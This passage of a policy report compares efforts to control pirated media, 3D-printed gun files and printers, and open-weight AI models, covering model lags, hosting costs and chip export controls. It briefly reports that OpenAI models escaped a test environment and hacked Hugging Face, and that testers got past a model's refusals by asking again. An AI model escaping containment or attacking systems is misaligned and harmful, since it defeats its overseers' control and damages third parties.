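The effect of blocking looks small next to the growth of streaming. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks gave British streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers, while Netflix alone gained 1.9 million in Britain between 2014 and 2015. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), their first analysis of the 2014 blocks, estimates that people who had used the blocked sites made 22% fewer visits to pirate sites in total. Only about 9% of the prevented visits turned into visits to a legal streaming site,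 though the true figure is probably higher because the data left out DVDs, downloads and rentals.

Streaming probably did more than enforcement to reduce file sharing, particularly for music, but each also made the other more effective. Blocking raised legal viewing most clearly once people had a cheap and easy service to switch to. In Brazil, students and unemployed people were the least likely to switch to Netflix, presumably because they couldn't afford it.

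Piracy is still enormous. MUSO, a British company that tracks it, counted about 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, down from about 229 billion in 2023. Television accounted for more than two fifths of the 2024 visits and music for only about 14 billion. This difference may be largely because one music subscription covers almost every well-known song, while television viewers have to pay for several services to see everything they want.

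Lawful substitutes would matter for AI too. If a government banned open-weight models, most people could use a hosted model, much as many pirates turned to Netflix. But a hosted model would be a poor replacement for people who needed to keep their data on their own machines or who wanted a model with its safeguards removed.

### *Cox v. Sony* and the duties of internet providers

The labels also tried to make internet providers cut off customers who kept sharing files. Sony and other music companies hired a firm that sent 163,148 infringement notices in about two years to Cox Communications, an American provider with about six million subscribers. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and temporary suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. A jury awarded the music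 companies $1 billion, but an appeals court later ordered the damages recalculated.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers despite knowing that they are infringing is not enough to prove intent. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its internet service has substantial lawful uses.

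Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. A 1998 law protects providers from some copyright claims if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor pointed out that providers no longer need this protection, so they have little reason to keep such policies. In her example, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who says his last provider cut him off because he had pirated for years. Thomas answered that the 1998 law only created defenses and never made providers liable.

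The *Cox* decision quickly changed other cases. Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026) reported that record labels dropped claims of $2.6 billion against Verizon and $1.6 billion against Optimum. AI developers may benefit too. Music publishers dropped some of their claims against Anthropic, probably because of *Cox*, according to Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues* (2026).

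The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority in *Cox* seemingly rejected an older test that made a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Napster lost partly under that test. It might still lose today, because it also lost for profiting from infringement it could have policed, and the justices did not review that kind of liability in *Cox*.

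*Cox* makes it harder to impose duties on intermediaries through lawsuits, but Congress can still create those duties, since the justices were interpreting the Copyright Act, which Congress can amend. They took a similar approach outside copyright in 2023, when they ruled that social media companies were not liable for a terrorist attack just because they knew ISIS used their platforms. If American lawmakers want internet providers, or hosts of AI models, to act on what they know about their users, they will probably have to require it by statute.

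In September 2026, some members of Congress introduced two bills that would let courts order providers to block foreign pirate sites. Most lawmakers had avoided the idea since huge online protests defeated a similar bill in 2012. Van der Sar explains in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* that one bill also covers VPNs and gives providers broad protection from liability, while the other excludes VPNs but reaches more of the smaller providers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the second bill, and its writer Katharine Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name* that blocking will not protect intellectual property. The British results suggest that blocking can help a little if courts block many sites at once. They also show why the bills differ on VPNs, which some heavy users of The Pirate Bay adopted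 as soon as their providers blocked it.

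## Have laws against gun files limited printed guns?

Unlike shared music, which hardly anyone feared, printed guns alarmed officials before most of them had seen one. A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital design, so someone with a printer and the right file can make a gun at home without a background check. Printed guns are one kind of "ghost gun", a weapon with no serial number that police can't trace to a buyer. The United States has tried since 2013 to stop people from publishing gun files, with very little success. But printed guns are still rare, probably because most Americans who want a gun can easily get a better one.

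### From the Liberator to the Commerce Department

The printer maker MakerBot imposed the first restriction. It responded to the December 2012 shooting that killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, by removing gun designs from Thingiverse, its site for sharing files, although the gunman had used factory-made guns. AIwire (2013) reported that Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, ran a library called DEFCAD for designs that Thingiverse would not carry.

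On May 5, 2013, the group released the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that fired a single shot. Politicians feared that people would carry it past metal detectors. Leland Yee, a California state senator, promised a ban, according to WILL's *Downloads for 3D-Printed Liberator Gun Reach 100,000*. On May 8 the State Department demanded that Wilson take down the Liberator and nine other files. The department treated the files as technical data about items on the Munitions List, which had covered encryption until 1996. Posting them where foreigners could download them might therefore be an illegal export.

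The demand came too late to contain the Liberator, which people had already downloaded more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Wilson obeyed, but he told Popular Science (2013) "we win" because copies remained on The Pirate Bay and Mega, a hosting service in New Zealand. Prindle, writing for the technology site Digital Trends, soon counted more than 2,000 sources sharing the file through The Pirate Bay.

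Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that the demand violated its freedom of speech. It lost the early rulings, but in June 2018 the Trump administration settled the case, agreeing to let the group publish its files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. The settlement caused new alarm, and eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it. On July 31, four days after Defense Distributed began uploading the files, a federal judge in Seattle blocked their release. President Trump wrote that day that selling printed guns to the public did not "seem to make much sense". Wilson began mailing the files to American customers instead, which export law did not forbid.

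In January 2020 the administration issued rules moving most civilian guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce kept a license requirement for posting ready-to-use files for a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun. The states sued again, and the files stayed under State Department control until an appeals court ruled against the states in April 2021. Six years of litigation had mainly settled which department was in charge. Meanwhile, hobbyists, many of them anonymous, had published designs far better than the Liberator.

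### Laws against having the file

Export law doesn't stop one American from giving a gun file to another, so several states have passed laws of their own. California allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to unlicensed people in the state. In February 2026 the state, joined by the San Francisco City Attorney, sued Gatalog under its gun laws. The City Attorney (2026) describes Gatalog as a group of websites and people distributing such code. In March, Washington's governor signed a law that regulates gun files and home manufacture, according to The Seattle Medium's *Gov. Ferguson Signs Bill Targeting 3D-Printed ‘Ghost Guns’* (2026). New York went further in May with a law that bans distributing the files, as well as possessing them with intent to make guns without a license, as The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) explains. Courts are still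 working out when such files count as protected speech.

Some other countries criminalize possession more broadly. In the Australian state of New South Wales, a person who has a digital blueprint for a printed gun without official permission faces up to 14 years in prison, whatever they meant to do with it. Singapore passed a similar ban in 2021. Canada's 2023 law is closer to New York's, because prosecutors must show that the person had the file in order to make or traffic guns.

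Simple possession is easier to prove than intent, but banning it also covers people who are only curious. Requiring intent protects them, though prosecutors then usually need other evidence, such as printed parts. Either way, police have to search someone's computer to find the file, and they rarely have grounds to until they suspect something else. The laws probably help more with punishing people who print guns than with keeping the files from them. Any effect on printing is hard to measure, because Australia, Singapore and Canada restrict ordinary guns much more tightly than the United States does.

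### The rule on gun kits

Most American ghost guns have come from kits of parts that buyers finish and assemble. Sellers long argued that an unfinished kit was not legally a gun. Between 2020 and 2021, recoveries of ghost guns nearly tripled in the cities surveyed by Everytown, an American gun control group. Los Angeles police recovered 1,921 in 2021, more than twice as many as the year before.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule covering kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns. Sellers must have a federal license, run background checks, record their sales and put serial numbers on the guns, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Opponents argued that a kit was not a "firearm" under the Gun Control Act of 1968.

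The Supreme Court upheld the rule on March 26, 2025, by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded that the act covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). He noted that people could assemble such kits in less than an hour and that one seller had named its product "Buy Build Shoot". The ruling doesn't settle the status of kits that require special tools or more expertise. The administration could still rescind the rule, according to OPB's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation banning 'ghost guns'* (2025).

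Growth in the number of privately made guns that police sent to the ATF for tracing slowed after the rule took effect in August 2022. The total was about 19,000 in 2021, just under 26,000 in 2022 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, with the last increase only about 7%. But other events could also have affected the totals. California passed its own restrictions in 2022, and cities sued Polymer80, the largest kit maker, which closed in 2024. Gun crime was also falling nationally. A Texas judge struck down the rule in mid-2023, and although the Supreme Court quickly put it back into force during the appeal, sellers had reason to doubt that it would last. The rule probably helped by making an easy purchase harder, but these totals aren't enough to determine how much.

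The rule does little about a gun that someone prints at home, because nobody sells it as a kit. Federal law generally lets adults who may legally own guns make one for their own use. Some states regulate the finished gun more strictly. Everytown counts 11 states that generally prohibit printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them, according to the Associated Press report *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026).

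### How many printed guns do police find?

No national count of printed guns exists. The federal total for privately made guns includes both printed guns and guns made from kits. The best figures for printed guns alone come from Everytown, which asked city police departments for their records.

| Guns recovered | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All privately made guns traced by the ATF | About 1,600 (2017) | Nearly 27,500 (2023) | Does not separate printed guns from kits |
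| Printed guns in 20 cities | 32 (2020) | 325 (2024) | Covers few police departments |
| Printed guns in New York City | 33 (2023) | 123 (2024) | One city with unusually strict gun laws |

The city figures appear in WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), an NPR story. Even after a tenfold rise, 325 guns is a small number. Everytown's full data set contains about 349,000 guns from 52 cities over five years. If the 20 cities were typical of the 52, printed guns were about 1% of what their police recovered in 2024. By comparison, four ordinary manufacturers (Glock, Taurus, Smith & Wesson and Ruger) made 55% of the guns recovered that year in the wider group of cities, according to Smoking Gun, a website about the gun industry.

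The true growth rate is uncertain. Everytown's figures on printed guns come from about two dozen of the nearly 18,000 police departments in the United States, according to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025). Officers may also have become better at recognizing printed guns, which would make the increase look steeper than it was. The figures count recovered guns, some of which police may have seized in searches before anyone fired them, so they don't measure how many people were shot with printed guns.

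The figures also miss printed parts that turn an ordinary pistol into a machine gun. These small, illegal conversion devices can be printed or imported as metal parts. According to Everytown, 28 cities reported recovering more than 1,100 of the kind that fits Glock pistols in 2024. Police would not record a reliable factory gun with a printed part as a printed gun, though it may well be more dangerous than a gun that is mostly plastic.

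### Printers that refuse to print guns

The newest proposals regulate printers instead of files. Printed guns depend on these machines, which companies sell openly, much as AI depends on chips. Interest in regulating printers grew after UnitedHealthcare's chief executive was killed in New York in December 2024, probably with a printed gun, according to police. Everytown sponsored a California bill, and lawmakers in New York and Washington introduced similar ones. All three would have required new printers to check each design and block the printing of gun parts.

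New York enacted its version in May 2026. It covers computer-controlled cutting machines as well as 3D printers, and exempts buyers who hold both state and federal gun licenses. The ban on selling printers without blocking technology won't start until around 2029. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a group of experts up to a year after they first meet to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. The ban begins a year after that. If the experts decide that blocking is not feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until they change their minds.

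California's law is weaker still. In June, the bill set fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 for selling a printer that did not comply. The August amendments removed both, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). The version that became law on September 26 depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards. If ASTM publishes a standard for blocking technology, California has two years to issue guidance or rules based on it. If ASTM has not published one by July 1, 2029, the state can stop checking, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The law also exempts printers that people already own, according to Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026).

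Washington's printer bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), failed in March. It would have required blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat, a standard almost no consumer product could meet.

The technical objection is that a printer cannot identify what it is making. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues in *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) that it simply follows the list of movements it receives. Software could compare each design with a library of known gun parts before printing starts, but many gun parts look like harmless objects. A barrel resembles a pipe, and an EFF official told Lieb that software might mistake an S-shaped wall hanger for a part used in machine guns. Requiring a closer match before blocking a design would stop fewer harmless prints but let more altered gun designs through. If printers had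 to send every design to an outside server for checking, their owners would also lose privacy and might expose trade secrets.

Photocopiers refuse to copy many banknotes because central banks print special patterns on them for machines to recognize. This doesn't show that 3D printers could block guns in the same way, because people who design guns have every reason to keep machines from recognizing their designs.

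Kerry Stevenson, who runs the trade site Fabbaloo, thinks that blocking can never work and that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard. Stevenson's *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) calls the California law "effectively neutered". An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software and could profit from a mandate, told Lieb that the technology is ready. Both claims go too far, because software can probably recognize a popular gun file that someone has downloaded and not changed, but it would have much more trouble with a deliberately disguised design.

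The June version of the California bill allowed for some missed guns and barred the state from requiring a perfect detection rate. Such blocking might stop a teenager who tries the first file he finds, but it would not stop a dealer who could buy a used printer, alter the software or order a machine from another state. The Association of 3D Printing, an industry group, supports the New York and California bills, but its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to change their designs or print them elsewhere.

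### What actually limits printed guns?

The supply of files has probably not limited printed guns since May 2013. Anyone who looks for a gun design can find one, and the designs have improved.

Skill was a bigger barrier in the early years, when home printers were less reliable. It still deters some people, but less so now that a printer can cost a few hundred dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the June bill, quotes a list of recent cases from Everytown. Police in San Jose found a teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and police in Santa Rosa had earlier arrested a 14-year-old for making a ghost gun with a printer. These cases show that a determined teenager can succeed, but not how many try and fail, because Everytown chose them to support its bill.

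A home printer can't make live ammunition. That is a serious obstacle in countries where people need a license to buy it, but much less of one in the United States, where it is widely available.

The easy availability of conventional guns best explains the low American numbers. The same analysis cites an estimate that American civilians own about 434 million guns. Printing a gun at home may be cheap, but it takes time and the gun may not work. A person who can't pass a background check can often buy a stolen or trafficked pistol instead. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun control group, told NPR that printed guns have so far mattered less where guns are easy to get and are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. The jump in New York City fits that pattern, as does the war in Myanmar, where rebels who had few weapons printed guns after the 2021 coup and then replaced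 many of them with captured military rifles.

If this is right, the rarity of printed guns is not evidence that laws against gun files work, and success in restricting other guns could make printing more attractive. The ATF's rule may already have pushed some people from kits to printers, since recoveries of printed guns kept rising while the growth in privately made guns slowed. Nobody has shown that the same buyers switched. But if many did, places with strict gun laws will most need a way to limit printing. So far, their options are bans on files that anyone can still find and printer rules that have not taken effect.

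## Is frontier AI distributed as files or served from data centers?

A law can do little to restrict a gun file, because anyone with a 3D printer can use it at home. But almost nobody outside the developers of the most capable AI models has the files for them. On December 3, 2026, the leading publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, meaning that Anthropic does not publish its weights. The best open-weight model then, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched the best closed models of about three months earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Frontier AI therefore reaches the public first as a service and some months later as a file. Even then, a model as large as Kimi needs hardware that few people own, so most of its users probably rent access to a copy that someone else runs.

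### Which models can people download?

In a September 1 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are available only as hosted services. Meta and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish weights. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss, and Google publishes those of its Gemma family, but neither company publishes the weights of its best models.

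An open-weight model can also start out as a hosted one. Moonshot opened Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to paying customers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because the model was good at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Until a developer releases the weights, it has as much control over its model as Anthropic has over Claude.

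### How much use does each kind get?

Open-weight models look dominant by some measures and secondary by others. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards software developers' requests to many models. It counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Mozilla reported that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Tunguz, a venture investor, put the open-weight share at 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to either open-weight or closed models.

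OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy directly from Anthropic or Google. The figures also count tokens rather than money, and Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that token counts understate sellers whose tokens cost 10–30 times more than others'. Closed models have only 31% of the tokens in Tunguz's sample, but they would receive about 82% of the money if their tokens cost ten times as much as open models' on average, and more than half if they cost 2.3 times as much.

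Actual price differences vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair could solve reliably. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a task cost $12.50 on Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at $15.17 and $6.12, a ratio of about 2.5.

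In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Developers who chose open models were 12 percentage points less likely to get them into a finished product. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so the first finding suits it, but it also published the second, which makes the survey more believable. However, the survey didn't measure how much developers used each model, so a programmer who runs a small open model for one feature counts as much as one who sends millions of requests to Claude. It also provides little information about what large companies spend.

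Downloads are an even poorer guide to use. Some come from automated systems fetching the same files again, and some people download a model but hardly use it. But a hosting company can download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, and closed models have no downloads.

None of these measures gives a share of all AI use. Together they suggest that software developers use open-weight models for a lot of cheap, high-volume work, while closed models probably bring in most of the revenue.

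### Renting a free model

All the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter ran on company servers. The developers who sent it could have downloaded the models for free but paid for access instead. Mozilla's survey helps explain why. The most common complaint about open models, from 27% of respondents, was the cost of computing and infrastructure, and 23% mentioned difficult deployment. Only 17% thought the models weren't good enough.

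Moonshot evidently expects other companies to make money by hosting Kimi K3. Its license lets anyone use and modify the model but requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. The threshold is $20 million in revenue, according to Lambert, and internal use is exempt, according to TechInformed. Lambert adds that courts have tested few such licenses, so it is unclear how well they would hold up against a host that ignored them.

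Some companies run open-weight models themselves, usually for a specific reason. Uren recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards, working as designed, blocked requests that contained real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face got around the safeguards easily because it had a substitute model and the hardware to run it.

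### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

Memory largely determines which computers can run a model. Large models run on specialized chips called accelerators, or GPUs, and normally the chips must hold all the weights in their own fast memory. The minimum number of chips is:

parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory of one accelerator

Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters, or weights. They would fill 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, which is a common format. Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight. If every weight were stored that way, the total would be 1.39 terabytes. The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes because some weights stay in a more precise format and groups of weights share an extra scaling number.

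AMD (2026) explains how to run Kimi K3 on its MI355X accelerator chips, which have about 309 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up 1,561 gigabytes, so six chips could hold them, but AMD uses eight, the number in one of its standard servers. Each chip holds about 205 gigabytes of weights, including some that must be copied onto every chip, and a conversation of a million tokens takes up roughly another 15. The remaining space is for other working memory.

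Kimi K3 uses only part of this for each token. Its designers divided most of the model into 896 "experts", and each token passes through only 16 of them, so about 103 billion parameters are active at a time. That saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Older chips have less memory, so running the model takes more of them. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out accelerators, uses 32 of the still older H100. On November 12, Spheron's spot prices, the cheap rates for spare capacity, were $70.40 an hour for those 32 chips and $53.92 an hour for eight of Nvidia's newer B300.

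At $53.92 an hour, running one copy of Kimi K3 nonstop for 30 days would cost about $39,000. Few individuals would pay that, but five hours would cost about $270. The hardware requirements therefore keep ordinary people from running the model at home, but a moderately funded criminal could still rent the hardware for an afternoon. Serving many customers takes much more hardware. Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 accelerators for commercial use, according to Northflank, another hosting company.

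Small models are much easier to run. Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The laptop's owner can run the model offline, without a host or cloud company. But Mistral 7B is far weaker than Kimi K3. According to Mozilla, even the best current model that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

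Small models improve quickly, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming GPU matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and the gap may have changed since. Benchmarks can also overstate what small models can do, because a model may do well on test questions and still handle long or unfamiliar work badly.

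### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. AISI, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Epoch AI and Raschka have all done this, with different results. Digital Watch reports CAISI's findings in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI has published a general estimate and one for cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

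| Tester and date | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

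Some of the disagreement between AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from when they stop counting. AISI counts up to the open model's release, while Epoch AI counted up to October. The choice of date matters because the gap grows as time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed. In Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it would be only four or five months behind, which brings the two estimates closer together.

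The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice. In *On Kimi K3*, he put it at least four months behind, with a best guess of six.

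It is less clear that open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI's two figures suggest they are, but it calculated them differently. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The model was similar to a closed model from December in general ability and to one from February in cybersecurity.

The trend is also uncertain, and a single strong release can change the lag more than a year of gradual progress does. AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its latest figure is shorter. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In Raschka's data, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 at its release in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

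All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between a developer's first private success and an open-weight equivalent is therefore probably longer than the table shows. This matters to a government that tests models before release.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and CAISI ran together shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards turned off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company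 network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading closed models completed 28.5.

But Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real one the nine failed attempts might have set off alarms.

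Open models then improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. In July, AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. By October, the open model GLM-5.3 was within two points of GPT-5.5 and five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, though some of those scores rest on only a few tests. By then the leading closed models had reached 171 on the index. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

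### What central service allows, and for how long

As long as only hosted models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor requests, refuse some of them, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A government with jurisdiction over the developer can require any of these measures. In June 2026, for example, an American order shut down two of Anthropic's models. AISI's testers found that little protection remains without such control. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused their hacking tasks, but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

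AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Evidence from 2026 suggests this period lasts three to eight months after a closed model's release. That is long enough to repair and distribute a lot of software, but not to replace the encryption the internet depends on.

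Central control weakens gradually after a model's weights are released. At first, anyone who wants to run a model the size of Kimi K3 must own or rent a server with eight modern accelerators, or the equivalent. Restrictions can therefore still be enforced, though imperfectly, through the companies that rent out such servers. If Epoch AI's 2025 finding still holds, a model that runs on a gaming computer matches the original frontier model within about a year. After that, people can run a model of that level without a host or cloud company.

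In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for attacks that use AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and he agreed. Tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest that he was too early, since the best open model was still well behind. But he was only slightly early, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score that same summer.

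The length of the delay depends heavily on a few Chinese developers. The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. Without the Chinese models, the public would have waited about six months for an open equivalent instead of three.

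## Can controls on computing power stop a model before it is trained?

Moonshot needed enough chips to train Kimi K3 before it could publish the model. A government that controls the chips might therefore stop a model before there are any weights to copy. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022. Its controls have probably limited Chinese developers' computing power, but those developers still train models only a few months behind the best American ones. The controls put almost no limit on developers inside the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are.

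### Why chips are easier to control than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives several reasons why compute, the processing used to train or run a model, is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished weights. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide were in the largest class in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas any number of developers can use a published algorithm at once. Finally, compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up the speed of each type.

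The supply chain is concentrated too. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American company Nvidia, which designs chips but has others manufacture them, had more than 90% of the market for data center GPUs when the paper appeared in 2024.

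These advantages weaken once a customer has the chips, because a server that holds eight of them fits in an ordinary truck. The paper lists other problems, including smuggling, specialized models that are dangerous but need little compute, and threats to privacy if officials monitor what people run. It recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. It also describes tools other than export controls, such as a chip register or a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs.

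### The arithmetic of a training run

A common rule of thumb estimates how much computing the main phase of training needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. To predict each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In a model divided into experts, such as Kimi K3, only the active parameters count.

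Take a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) active parameters, close to Kimi K3's 103 billion, and assume that its developer trains it on 30 trillion (3 × 10¹³) tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nvidia's H100 chip can deliver around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, or about 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 52 days. The same run would take 17 months with 1,000 chips and more than 1,400 years with one.

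Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. At two operations per active parameter, a 1,000-token answer needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second of arithmetic on one H100. A model this large does need the memory of many chips. A chip shortage can therefore prevent a training run, but it can hardly stop someone who already has the weights from running one copy.

Some laws use a FLOP count to decide which developers they cover, and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would include this example.

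### American chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first major rule on October 7, 2022. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes one aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries. China's policy is to make its best commercial AI available to its military, so American officials could not easily restrict military AI without also restricting commercial AI. Public fear of AI had little to do with the rule, which came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

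The first limits depended heavily on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could get around these limits by understating the speed or by selling chips with adjustable speeds. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this was inefficient. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip it designed to stay within the American limits.

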